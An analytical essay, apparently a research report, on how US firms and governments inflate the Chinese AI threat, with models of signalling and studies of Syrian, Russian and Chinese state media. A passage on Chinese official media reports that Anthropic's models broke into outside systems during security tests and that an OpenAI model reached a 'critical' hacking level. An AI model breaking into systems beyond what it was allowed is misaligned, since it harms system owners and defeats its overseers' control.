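Company heads were making claims about Chinese AI well before any president faced political trouble over it. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Seven years later, the US-China commission still had no evidence of such a project to offer.

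In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of users. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. His position resembled that of a leader in trouble at home, but he too was arguing about rules that the senators were considering, so his warning was lobbying as much as distraction.

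Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems, told a House subcommittee on the armed forces that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If he meant private investment, the claim was badly wrong. Transformer notes that Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, raised about $2 billion over several funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. If he meant military spending, outsiders can't check the claim, because China does not publish what its armed forces spend on AI. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win "the AI War".

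In 2024, opponents of the California bill SB 1047 cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". That prediction was never tested, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He said it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were, so the veto does not show that the warning about China worked.

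OpenAI used the argument most broadly, mentioning China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan and bringing it into every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. Such claims multiplied as the midterms approached. Kevin O'Leary, a businessman who wanted to build a nine-gigawatt data centre in Utah against local opposition, said on CNN that anyone who wanted China to lead should "just stop building data centers". Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. One of its aims was to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

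WIRED also reported on a campaign by the advocacy group Build American AI that used social media influencers. But the industry emphasised economic benefits when it wanted to win over particular communities. On the day Trump wrote that China could not be happier, a group linked to Leading the Future announced an advertising campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin about the economic benefits of data centres.

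As Glaeser's model predicts, the speakers made each claim while seeking a contract, a grant, a permit or the defeat of a bill. But Transformer chose its examples to show how companies use the race, so they aren't evidence of how often company heads talk about China when nothing is at stake.

### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

Benjamin Friedman, who wrote the Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation, offers an explanation that does not depend on the president's popularity. He starts from economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot to gain organise more easily than large groups in which each person loses a little. Learning about a distant threat takes time, and most people reasonably decide it isn't worth the effort. The public therefore hears about threats mainly from people who gain from responding to them.

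Suppose a law that blocks state AI rules would be worth $1 billion a year to five companies and cost 130 million households $10 each. The public would lose $1.3 billion, more than the companies gained. But each company would have $200 million a year at stake, while no household would spend an evening studying the issue over $10. Suppose instead that a data centre adds $600 a year to the electricity bills of 2,000 households. The total cost is $1.2 million, about a thousandth as much, but each household has enough at stake to go to a public meeting.

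Friedman concludes that governments adopt expensive and aggressive policies against a threat when the gains go to a few groups and the costs are spread thinly. When the costs also fall on a few groups, he expects a fight and a more balanced result. The record on AI fits this well, because warnings about China met little organised resistance when they were used to support Pentagon contracts, and much more when they were used to support data centres that raised neighbours' bills.

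He also borrows the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's picture of politics as a street fight with a crowd watching. The losing side tries to draw the crowd in, and can do so by invoking a foreign danger. When residents were winning local fights over data centres in 2026, Trump sought support from the rest of the country by presenting each one as part of a contest with China. The residents' allies had already sought national support by making data centres an issue in national elections.

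Friedman's account fits the AI industry less well on who gives the warnings. He argues that weapons makers seldom warn about enemies themselves, because they are too obviously biased, and leave it to officers, politicians and the experts they fund. The heads of AI companies often give such warnings in their own names, probably because their companies build the technology and audiences therefore treat them as experts as well as salesmen. The industry also places people in government. Jacob Helberg, who said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, advised the head of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, and later became an under secretary of state.

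If companies were simply reporting on China, they would presumably draw similar conclusions from it. Instead, as Transformer's reporting shows, they use it to support opposite policies:

| Company or group | Argument about China | Policy it supports | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | China could overtake the United States if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter limits on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |
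| Nvidia | America wins by selling its technology everywhere | Looser limits on chip exports | More customers for its chips |
| Scale AI and Palantir | The country that brings AI into its forces fastest will win | More Pentagon spending on AI | Military contracts |
| American Edge Project | A patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead | Fewer state rules | Lighter regulation for Meta, its funder |

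Friedman anticipates Nvidia's position when he writes that export industries may play down a threat if the response would cost them customers. Competing interests therefore correct some exaggeration, but only where a company loses money from it, and no large company loses money when another says that safety rules help China.

### Speakers who believe it

A claim can serve a speaker's interests and still be sincere. Friedman himself allows that new leaders repeat warnings about threats either because it is politically safe or because they believe them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a set of beliefs that would make alarm about China sincere. On this view, once AI can do AI research, progress will speed up so much that no other country can catch the leader, which will soon be able to disarm everyone else easily. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote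 in 2024 that a lead of months could then be decisive. Someone who believes this can be terrified of a rival seven months behind without overstating its abilities.

Aschenbrenner soon started an investment fund that put money into energy, chips and data centres. Critics can cite the fund as a motive for raising alarm, but it would lose money if his forecast was wrong, so it is also some evidence that he believed the forecast. His behaviour therefore cannot show whether he acted from self-interest or belief.

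A speaker's willingness to give something up is a better sign of belief. For years Amodei warned that China might overtake the United States, and the warning supported the export limits his company wanted. In September 2026 he called for slower AI development, which would also hold back Anthropic. Trump treated this as proof of bad faith, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could ruin them. Under the signalling model, the call is instead evidence of sincerity, although listeners should discount it a little because a large company can afford to comply with rules that would put smaller competitors out of business.

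Officials in the Biden administration also seem to have believed in the AI race with China. Two journalists who interviewed them on the condition that they not be named reported that every conversation came back to China. The officials knew they were talking to the press, so they were less candid than they would have been in a private memo.

Sincere belief is a weaker explanation for the Trump administration's rhetoric. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction", yet the administration still spoke of a race. It redefined winning as having the world run on American technology. That is a reasonable goal for trade policy, but a lead of a few months matters much less in an ordinary contest for customers. The administration kept its urgent tone after several of its officials had given up the idea that AGI was imminent, which had been the main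 reason for urgency.

### When fear helps a policy

Rosenberg does not think leaders should avoid talking about threats, and she gives examples in which fear helped pass useful laws. In 1947 President Truman won funding for Greece and Turkey by describing a worldwide communist danger in terms his adviser Dean Acheson later called "clearer than truth". Eisenhower spent the late 1950s playing down the missile threat, but his administration still used Sputnik to win both parties' support for a large education bill. In 2022 fear of China helped pass the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chip factories.

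Rosenberg advises politicians never to inflate the Chinese threat deliberately, to describe it as accurately and narrowly as possible, and to avoid attaching it to unrelated goals. By that standard, a warning about Chinese chipmaking is a fair argument for chip subsidies, while OpenAI's use of China to support looser copyright rules is the kind of link she warns against. Using China to argue for data centres falls between the two, because computing power affects the capability gap but no single data centre determines its size.

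She also cites research that found an external threat can reduce political division when the danger is vivid and politicians of both parties describe it the same way. Neither condition held in 2026. Most people never see a rival's AI improve, and the two parties' candidates disagreed about whether China or the AI companies posed the greater danger.

Her other case, climate change, may be a closer match for data centres than the Cold War. Decades of warnings have not produced as much action as campaigners wanted, and she argues that fear works especially badly when people feel they are being asked for sacrifices. She suggests that politicians try other appeals, such as economic opportunity. Trump made an appeal of this kind in November, when he advised communities to bargain for the companies' money. It addressed the complaint about electricity bills, which talk of China had not.

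Even a successful appeal to fear can limit a leader's later choices. After Truman's speech, Republicans asked why he was not doing more to stop communism in China. In 1948 he approved aid for the Chinese Nationalists to protect his plans for Europe, although he expected the aid to be wasted. Similarly, a president who says that whoever wins AI wins everything makes a later safety agreement with China harder to defend. When Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

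American talk of an AI race also weakens the position of people in China who want limits on AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

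## State-controlled media: models and studies of state newspapers

Reporters, political opponents and independent testers could publicly contradict American officials' claims about China in 2026, whereas hardly anyone can do this where the state controls the media. That ought to make exaggeration more common, but state control also affects how much people believe the news and how much a leader needs to frighten them.

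### The signalling model without a free press

In the signalling model, only the risk of exposure stops a leader under pressure from exaggerating. Censorship nearly eliminates that risk because journalists who find out the truth can't publish it. Every leader under pressure can therefore exaggerate freely.

People who understand this will discount the news heavily. Suppose again that the rival is strong in 30 of 100 situations. If 60 percent of leaders are under pressure, an alarm has only a 42 percent chance of being true, so people who reason this way won't back a costly response.

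Exaggeration works much better if part of the audience is credulous. If 40 percent of people fully believe every warning, and the rest put the chance that the rival is strong at only 42 percent after hearing one, the average estimate after a warning is 65 percent. Over all 100 situations, people on average put that chance at 47 percent, while a fully rational audience would average the true figure of 30 percent.

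Although the average belief is 0.65, only the credulous 40 percent are certain and everyone else is unconvinced, so a leader who needed a majority would lose. This might be enough for an autocrat who needs only a committed minority and silence from the rest.

Censorship also hides the leader's own troubles. If sceptics could see those troubles, they would believe only secure leaders' warnings. When they can't, they put the chance that a warning is true at 0.42, whoever gives it. This helps troubled leaders a little but hurts secure leaders a lot, because even their true warnings no longer persuade sceptics.

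Governments cannot stop people from checking some claims against their own experience. Arturas Rozenas, a political scientist at New York University, explains in Stats and Stories' *How Autocrats Use Statistics* that someone in a provincial Russian town may not know whether there was a protest in St Petersburg, but does know that prices have risen and that the neighbours can't find work. A rival's AI is more like the distant protest than local prices, because few people can compare foreign systems for themselves, especially if their government blocks access to them.

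### Viewers who can switch off

A government that distorts the news too much may lose its audience. Gehlbach and Sonin (2014) model this problem in *Government control of the media*. In their model, citizens follow the news because it is useful to them, and bias makes it less useful.

In this example with invented numbers, people who ignore the news assume that the rival is weak, and they are right in 70 of 100 situations. Honest news would make them right in all 100, a gain of 30, and each false alarm reduces that gain by one. Suppose 80 percent of people watch if the gain is at least 5, while the other 20 percent are busier and watch only if it is at least 20.

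| False alarms in 100 situations | All alarms | Share who still watch | Average share of people alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100% | 30% |
| 10 | 40 | 100% | 40% |
| 25 | 55 | 80% | 44% |
| 26 or more | 56 or more | 0% | 0% |

Going from 10 false alarms to 25 lets the government alarm slightly more people on average, but it loses a fifth of its viewers. A government that badly needs citizens to fight or make sacrifices will accept that loss, while one that earns advertising money from the audience may not. In Gehlbach and Sonin's general results, bias is likewise greater when the government particularly wants citizens to act in ways that serve its aims but not necessarily their own interests. Large advertising markets reduce bias, but they also give the government more reason to nationalise private media.

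Russian audiences have put up with more bias than this model might suggest. Simonov and Rao, in *Demand for Online News under Government Control*, analysed Russians' browsing records and found that the average reader disliked pro-government slant but kept returning to state-owned sites, partly because other websites sent them there. Blum (2023), in *Preferring Propaganda*, showed Russians news with the source hidden and found that regular viewers of state news still preferred the state's version.

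Many of these viewers know that state news is biased. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, describes surveys in which more than 2,000 people watched news from a state channel and a more balanced private one. Most of those who recognised the state channel's bias did not turn away from it. Shirikov (2023) argues that propaganda works by affirming what a regime's supporters already think, and finds that they trust state media more than independent media.

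If Shirikov is right, the people who believe state media are mostly those who agree with the government. They would readily believe that a disliked rival is plotting against them, but might resist the claim that it is cleverer than they are. Their loyalty can also weaken. Re: Russia reports that Russian television propaganda seems to have lost much of its power in 2024 and 2025, as the war in Ukraine dragged on.

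### Propaganda as a show of strength

Huang (2015) argues that governments keep broadcasting propaganda most people don't believe because it shows their strength, whatever its content. He compares this to burning money in public, since only a strong government has the resources to impose tedious messages on a whole society. One of his examples is *Xinwen Lianbo*, the main evening news programme on Chinese state television, which has kept its stiff style despite widespread ridicule and many calls for reform.

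Huang tested the idea on students taking compulsory political education courses at a Chinese university. Only 8.0 percent had studied for the courses even somewhat actively. Students who remembered more of the content were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it was good at keeping social control and less willing to take part in dissent.

Abandoned Footnotes' *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) questions the explanation, since students who remember more may be more able and so better judges of the government's strength. In a reply beneath the post, HF notes that the study compares students with similar academic standing. That answers the objection about ability, but a cautious student might still both pay more attention in class and be less willing to protest. An experiment by Huang (2018) is better evidence because Huang controlled who saw the propaganda.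 Crude propaganda lowered people's opinion of the regime but still deterred them from protesting.

Some autocracies use propaganda to persuade rather than intimidate. Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter studied state-run newspapers in 68 countries and found that persuasive propaganda is much more likely where an autocrat faces some electoral constraint, according to the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2018). Newspapers that aim to persuade occasionally admit damaging facts so that readers will believe the rest.

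A regime that wants to look strong has good reason to boast about its own technology but little reason to exaggerate a rival's. A regime that wants to persuade readers may have to admit that a rival is ahead where they can see this for themselves, but that gives it no obvious reason to overstate what the rival can do.

### Syria's newspapers, 1987 to 2018

Syria was too weak to fight Israel again after its defeats, but its leaders could keep talking about the threat. In March 2001, members of the ruling party asked Vice President Abdel Halim Khaddam why the government had not done more about corruption. He replied that Syria was at war, so domestic reform was not the priority.

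Alrababa’h and Blaydes read the front page of almost every issue of the state daily *Tishreen* from 1987 to 2002. About a quarter of the headlines were about Israel, and all of those were negative. The share was especially high when the first Palestinian uprising began in December 1987 and when Israel attacked Lebanon in April 1996.

The share fell by 2 to 10 percentage points during six periods of peace diplomacy between 1989 and 2000. Alrababa’h and Blaydes suggest that the government was preparing Syrians for normal relations with Israel. They ran a permutation test, which reshuffles the data many times to see how often a fall of that size would appear by chance. Only the falls in the first and last periods remained statistically significant. The share may also have fallen because Israel did fewer things worth reporting while the two sides were talking.

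Alrababa’h and Blaydes collected 64,977 articles from the newspaper *Al-Thawrah*, which began putting its articles online in 2005. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates each group's share of each article. They compared coverage before and after the uprising against President Bashar al-Assad began in March 2011.

| Topic | Change in share of coverage after March 2011 |
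|---|---|
| Foreign conspiracies against Syria | +5.1 percentage points |
| National unity | +3.1 |
| Assad | −2.8 |
| Israel and Palestine | −3.5 |

Large protests broke out in the southern Syrian city of Der'a on 15 March. The newspaper *Al-Ba'th* first mentioned events there a week later, in a report about damaged property. On 30 March *Al-Thawrah* quoted unnamed Lebanese figures who said that the subversion in Syria served Israel's plan to divide the Arab countries.

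This is strong evidence that a government whose survival was threatened turned to foreign enemies, but it covers only one uprising in one country. The study does not measure domestic pressure before 2011, and the two peaks in coverage it highlights followed events abroad. It also counts the subjects of articles without checking whether their claims were true. Gulf states and Turkey later supported the rebels, so stories about foreign involvement that had little basis in March 2011 were partly true a year later. The newspapers also wrote mainly about what foreigners intended, and a state press can use foreign threats in this way for decades without overstating a rival's technology.

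### Blame on Russian television

A government in economic trouble can manipulate the news in several ways. Rozenas and Denis Stukal divide such manipulation into four types, which the Comparative Politics Newsletter summarises. Censorship and distortion change the facts that people receive. Without changing the facts, distraction changes what people pay attention to, and selective attribution changes whom they hold responsible. In these terms, overstating a rival's AI is distortion, diversionary rhetoric is distraction, and scapegoating is selective attribution.

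Rozenas and Stukal examined more than 300,000 reports broadcast over 17 years by Russia's state-controlled Channel One. Rozenas told Stats and Stories that they had expected the channel to censor bad economic news but detected no sign that it did. The channel reported bad news and blamed it on global markets or foreign governments, especially that of the United States. It credited President Vladimir Putin with about a quarter of the good economic news, while the share of bad news it attributed to him was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

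Rozenas thinks the channel left economic news alone because viewers can see the economy for themselves. He notes that Russian state media do suppress news of protests and official corruption, which most people can't observe. By the same reasoning, a government has much more freedom to distort news about a foreign rival's AI than news about prices.

But scapegoating doesn't require a capable rival. When the rouble fell to a record low in October 2014, the television host Dmitry Kiselyov blamed global economic changes, the war in Ukraine and Western sanctions, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Stance on Ruble Crisis Echoed by Russian State Media*. He added that Russia's dependence on oil tempted the United States to exploit Russia's weakness. This made the United States look hostile, but it was not a claim about American technology.

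State control also affects how often a foreign country appears in the news. In *Priming for War*, La Lova (2025) studied the takeover of RBC TV, a relatively independent business channel. RBC lost its managers in May 2016 after government pressure, and many of its journalists resigned. La Lova compared the channel's coverage before and after the takeover with reports from Interfax, a private news agency that kept its management. Any general increase in news from Ukraine should have appeared in both.

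RBC's share of stories mainly about Ukraine rose by up to 40 percent relative to this comparison, depending on the date chosen for the change. A 40 percent increase would take a channel from 10 such stories in 100 to 14. RBC's coverage also became modestly more negative and more similar to that of some, but not all, state channels. This is better evidence about control than a comparison between countries, because the owner changed while the audience, language and war stayed the same. But it concerns one channel, and La Lova does not claim that the coverage changed viewers' opinions.

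### Press freedom and conflict

In the 1990s the political scientist Douglas Van Belle argued that press freedom helps to explain why democracies rarely fight one another. When two countries both have a free press, each public gets news from the other country that it regards as legitimate, which makes it harder for leaders to demonise the opponent. He found that such pairs of countries seldom fought deadly conflicts with each other.

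Researchers can test such arguments with the Global Media Freedom Dataset, described in the Comparative Politics Newsletter. It classifies every country's media for each year from 1948 to 2016. But countries with a free press also tend to have competitive elections, independent courts and more wealth, so it is hard to tell which of these keeps the peace. The dataset also gives each country only one label per year, which can't show whether its leaders exaggerated anything.

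*Media Freedom, Political Knowledge, and Participation* finds that citizens know less about politics and take less part in it where the government owns more of the media and does more to control the news. If control causes this, it could enlarge the credulous share of the audience as well as protect leaders from exposure. The causation might also run the other way, since governments may find it easier to take over the media where people pay little attention to politics.

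Media control can also produce mistaken beliefs that the government did not want. UC Merced's *Study* summarises Huang's view that information control in China leaves people with oversimplified ideas about foreign countries, and that mistrust of the government makes them turn to unofficial sources that may be no more reliable. So if citizens of an autocracy overrate or underrate a rival's AI, researchers can't assume they learned this from the state press.

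### Why control can reduce overstatement

A government that can suppress bad news has less need to distract people from it. Fravel makes this point about China, and in the signalling model this could make warnings more reliable. Suppose that 60 percent of leaders are in trouble, but censors hide two-thirds of these cases well enough that the leader doesn't need a distraction. Only 20 percent of leaders then exaggerate. In 100 situations there are 14 false alarms instead of 42, and an alarm has a 68 percent chance of being true.

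Russian state media and officials have suppressed bad economic news. When the rouble reached 40 to the dollar on 6 October 2014, the two main state channels did not report this in their main evening bulletins. The commentator adamure writes in the newsletter *Fiddling the Figures (?) While Moscow Burns* that the Russian government usually ignores a crisis at first. Officials stayed silent about a fuel shortage, and adamure says they blame foreign agents only if a problem gets worse. The Bell's *Putin increasingly divorced from reality of Russian economy* reports that the state is concealing more data on the economy's performance.

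These examples seem to conflict with the work of Rozenas and Stukal, who did not find censorship of economic news. But one item missing on one evening may not show up in a pattern that covers 17 years, and their data end well before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which gave the state more to hide.

In a model by Guriev and Treisman, a dictator can censor criticism, bribe the elite to stay silent, or issue propaganda that blames economic failure on outside conditions. Censorship and bribes use money that would otherwise support living standards, so a poorer dictator might turn to propaganda instead.

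Scholars disagree about whether autocrats use propaganda in place of repression or alongside it. Talgatova (2026), reviewing research on how autocrats control information, contrasts work that treats the two as alternatives with newer work in which they reinforce each other and often rise together. If censorship and exaggeration also rise together, the governments that censor most will exaggerate most, and the example above will be misleading.

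Whether a government overstates a rival's AI capabilities may depend on the type of trouble it faces at home. Censors can hide a scandal or a protest in another city, but they can't hide the price of bread. If governments exaggerate only where censorship fails, overstatement in autocracies should rise with inflation and unemployment but hardly at all with scandals. In democracies, where reporters can publish scandals, it might rise with scandals as well as economic trouble.

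Embarrassment also restrains autocrats from overstating a rival's technology. Rozenas says that modern autocrats justify their rule largely by claiming to manage the economy well, and a foreign country with much better technology undermines that claim. *Twisted tongue*, an article on the limits of Chinese propaganda, notes that regimes broadcast negative news about foreign countries partly to make other political systems look undesirable. The Kennan Institute describes how Russian television covered the collapse of Monarch, a British airline most Russians had never heard of. The coverage suggested that businesses fail everywhere, so Russia's troubles were not unusual.

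A regime that regularly reports a rival's failures can't easily announce that the rival has built the world's best AI, but it can still call the rival dangerous. According to La Lova, Russian television showed the West as both decaying and threatening, and Russian science and the Russian military as thriving. State control may therefore lead media to exaggerate a rival's hostility while understating its capability.

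A government gains from admitting that a rival is ahead, however, when it wants its engineers to work harder or wants to explain heavy spending on chips. It may also tell foreigners and its own citizens different things. *Selling War at Home and Abroad* compares two Russian state outlets during the invasion of Ukraine, RIA Novosti for domestic readers and RT for foreign ones. RT put more emphasis on other countries' responsibility for the war and on the risk of nuclear escalation. A researcher studying claims about AI therefore needs to know which audience each article was written for.

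### Partial control in democracies

Governments in democracies can't usually order newspapers to print a claim, but they can make it harder to check. They classify documents, as the US executive branch did with its intelligence on Iraq, and they choose which reporters to brief and admit to official buildings. In February 2025 the White House began excluding Associated Press reporters from some events because the agency kept using the name Gulf of Mexico after Trump changed it to Gulf of America.

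Even a small restriction on information can make exaggeration worthwhile. In the earlier example, exaggeration stopped once the chance of exposure passed 0.25. Suppose a leak, a congressional inquiry and an outside expert each have an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a false claim. The chance that at least one succeeds is 27 percent, so leaders stay honest. If the government stops the leaks, the chance falls to 19 percent and exaggeration becomes worthwhile again. Voters who notice the change will no longer fully believe warnings, and Colaresi's work suggests this would also shrink the rally in support that a leader can expect in a crisis.

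In September 2025 the US Defense Department introduced a restriction of this kind, telling reporters with Pentagon passes to accept new rules or lose their access. Under the rules, officials had to approve information for release even if it was unclassified, and the department could treat a reporter who sought unauthorised information from its staff as a security risk. Nearly all major news organisations, including Fox News, refused. Their reporters handed in their passes in October and continued to cover the department from outside.

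Other institutions often decide how far such restrictions go. In an essay on Latin America summarised in the Comparative Politics Newsletter, Marisa Kellam argues that a leader's attack on the media succeeds or fails depending on whether legislators, judges and civil society are willing and able to resist. Corduneanu-Huci and Hamilton (2022) observe in *Selective Control* that governments increasingly use censorship alongside democratic backsliding and security threats, and that censors target particular outlets and journalists. A government could therefore silence the few reporters who understood a subject while barely changing an average measure of press freedom.

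Democracies sometimes ban foreign state media, as the European Union did with Russian outlets in 2022. *Censorship in Democracy* (2026) finds that after the ban, the share of EU users' tweets that were about the outlets' five main topics of the day fell by 17 percent. A survey experiment in the same paper gives tentative evidence that such bans may weaken the norms they are meant to protect. The banned outlets were poor checks on European governments, but governments could later use the power to ban broadcasters against better ones.

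Rules about press passes have little effect on claims about released AI models, because anyone can test those models. They matter more for military AI. Most of the people who know how advanced China's military AI is work for defence and intelligence agencies, and a reporter without a pass has fewer chances to ask them whether a minister's warning is accurate.

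## What Chinese and Russian official media say about American AI

If a state-controlled press exaggerates a rival's hostility more than its abilities, the pattern should appear in Chinese official statements about American AI. These statements discuss what American AI can do, how hostile the United States is, how much Americans exaggerate the Chinese threat, and how far China has come.

China's main official outlets are *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper; Xinhua, the state news agency; and the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to *People's Daily*. Outsiders mostly read their English editions, which are written for foreigners and are an imperfect guide to what people in China read.

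### What American AI can do

The most specific official claim came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose ministry runs China's intelligence services and secret police. He published an article on AI risks on 13 September 2026 in the magazine of China's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries could now find software flaws in bulk and link them into attacks automatically, endangering China's critical infrastructure.

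British and American tests of hacking in simulated networks largely support Chen, but the networks had no active defenders. The tests therefore don't establish his claim that cybersecurity was entering a phase of fully automated attack and defence. Martin adds that reports of software flaws had reached record levels without a matching rise in attacks. But in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a warning similar to Chen's. Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

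According to *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026), he also argued that the American military's use of AI in the Iran war showed that the way countries fight had changed fundamentally. Outsiders can't easily check this claim because they don't know how much AI contributed.

Chen had an institutional reason to raise the alarm, since he wanted tighter party control over AI and his ministry would presumably help enforce it. The U.S. Air Force had a similar motive for its missile estimates, and neither motive depends on trouble at home.

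The *Global Times* took its claims about American capabilities from American companies. On 14 September, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. It also reported that OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking in the company's own safety rules. Both statements were accurate. The article used them to argue that Washington was neglecting real dangers in its hurry to beat China, which did not require exaggerating American AI.

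One official document made American AI progress look slower than it was. Xinhua's *全文｜“人工智能+媒体”全球发展年度蓝皮书（2026）* (2026), a report on AI and the news media that the agency's research institute published in November, puts the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete at about seven months. It credits the figure to METR, an American research institute, but that was METR's estimate for the years since 2019. In January 2026, METR had put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The mistake is probably careless, since the old figure makes Chinese progress look slower too.

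The same document includes a short history of AI since 2022. It names ChatGPT and Sora, two OpenAI products, without mentioning that they are American, then DeepSeek-R1, which it calls an independently developed Chinese model. It names no model for 2026. A reader would learn that the technology was advancing quickly but not that American companies were ahead.

Official writers have a reason to admit that foreigners are strong, since a powerful rival can motivate citizens to work hard on AI. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* describes a *People's Daily* editorial that blamed China's historical weakness on turning away from the latest technology. But the Chinese Communist Party also treats AI as a source of national pride, which limits how much its newspapers can praise American models.

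### How hostile America is

Claims about hostility were much stronger. On 12 September Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development. The next day a *Global Times* editorial called it a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The editors wrote that its true purpose was to hold back Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance.

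ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) lists the measures that the editorial attributed to this hidden agenda:

- a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines
- action against distillation
- better security to stop the theft of model weights

The editors were describing an agenda that Amodei had published himself. He wanted tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and Qian quotes him as writing that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible".

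The editors overstated American hostility in two respects. They treated proposals by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as a plan by Washington, although President Trump rejected the main one, a slowdown, that same day. Their claim about chips was better supported, because export controls were already government policy. They also claimed that the aim was to exclude China from AI governance, but KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei had written that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. ABC Color's summary shows that the editors knew this, since they accused him of wanting to strangle China's progress first and negotiate afterwards.

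*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026), reprinted from *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese expert who called Amodei's claims "hostile" and "groundless". Amodei had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. That is a judgement about the future, so no measurement could show that it was groundless. The alleged commercial motives would explain his support for export limits better than his call for a slowdown.

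Beijing was using this response before AI became the main subject of dispute. In September 2024, a defence ministry spokesperson said Washington talked about a Chinese threat only to justify expanding its own forces, according to People's Daily's *China slams United States' touting of so-called "China military threat"* (2024). ABC Color notes that the Chinese government answers criticism of its military spending the same way. If officials give the same reply on military matters and on AI, it reveals little about how they assess American AI.

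### American exaggeration and Chinese progress

*From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (*People's Daily*, 10 June 2026) describes American warnings about Chinese AI as "threat inflation" that serves domestic industry and geopolitical strategy. American critics use the same term to accuse the United States of the same thing. The article starts with WIRED's story about paid influencers, then discusses intelligence reports, congressional hearings and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek.

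The article's charge of exaggeration is partly right, as American companies' submissions and advertising show. But two of its examples are weak. It calls the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment "hysterical", partly for stating that China wants to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, though China's 2017 plan set a very similar goal for that year. The other weak example is CAISI, which had found DeepSeek's models well behind American ones on several tests, a finding that makes Chinese AI look less threatening.

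*People's Daily* also overstated China's progress. It described "significant shifts in the balance of AI capabilities between the two countries" and said China had not "fully surpassed" the United States on certain measures of the most advanced AI, which implies that China leads on the others. American models were still ahead on Epoch AI's index and in CAISI's tests.

Beijing can boast about Chinese AI and call fear of it exaggerated without contradicting itself, because its position is that China is strong and means no harm. But the boasts make American alarm more reasonable, at least for readers who doubt China's intentions.

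### The same remarks in two languages

On 14 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the slowdown calls. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not mention American capabilities or name Amodei. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) gives his answer in English. The Chinese phrase translated as "fear-mongering" is milder, closer to "spreading threat narratives of all kinds".

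The reporter's question also differs between the English and Chinese versions. In English, the reporter said Amodei had argued that "a Chinese advantage" in AI would endanger American security. In Xinhua's Chinese report, the reporter said Amodei had warned about China *maintaining* a lead (保持领先), which implies that China already has one. Amodei had written about the lead that American companies hold, so Chinese readers could wrongly conclude that a prominent American thought China was ahead.

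This is one verb in a reporter's question, and a hurried editor might have chosen it without any political purpose. But Xinhua publishes thousands of stories in both languages, and a researcher could compare them systematically to see whether Beijing tells foreigners something different from what it tells its own citizens, and whether the differences usually favour China.

### Summits and the economy

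If domestic trouble or diplomacy affects what official media write, the timing of these statements should show it.

| Date in 2026 | Official statement | What prompted it | Nearest meeting of Trump and Xi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | *People's Daily* on American "threat inflation" | WIRED's report in May | The month before, in China |
| 25 June | *People's Daily* on attempts to "smear" Chinese AI | Recent American criticism | The month before, in China |
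| 13 September | *Global Times* on the "Cold War playbook" | Amodei's essay, one day earlier | 11 days later, in Washington |
| 14 September | Foreign ministry on threat narratives | Amodei's essay, two days earlier | 10 days later, in Washington |

Chinese official media continued their criticism around the summits, but the summits may have influenced whom they blamed. On 25 June, People's Daily (2026) praised the two presidents' talks and accused "some US institutions, technology companies and political figures" of spreading false stories. In September, the *Global Times* focused on Amodei. Both outlets could attack American hostility without insulting the president Xi was about to meet. Testing whether summits soften this language would require comparing it with statements from months when no meeting was near.

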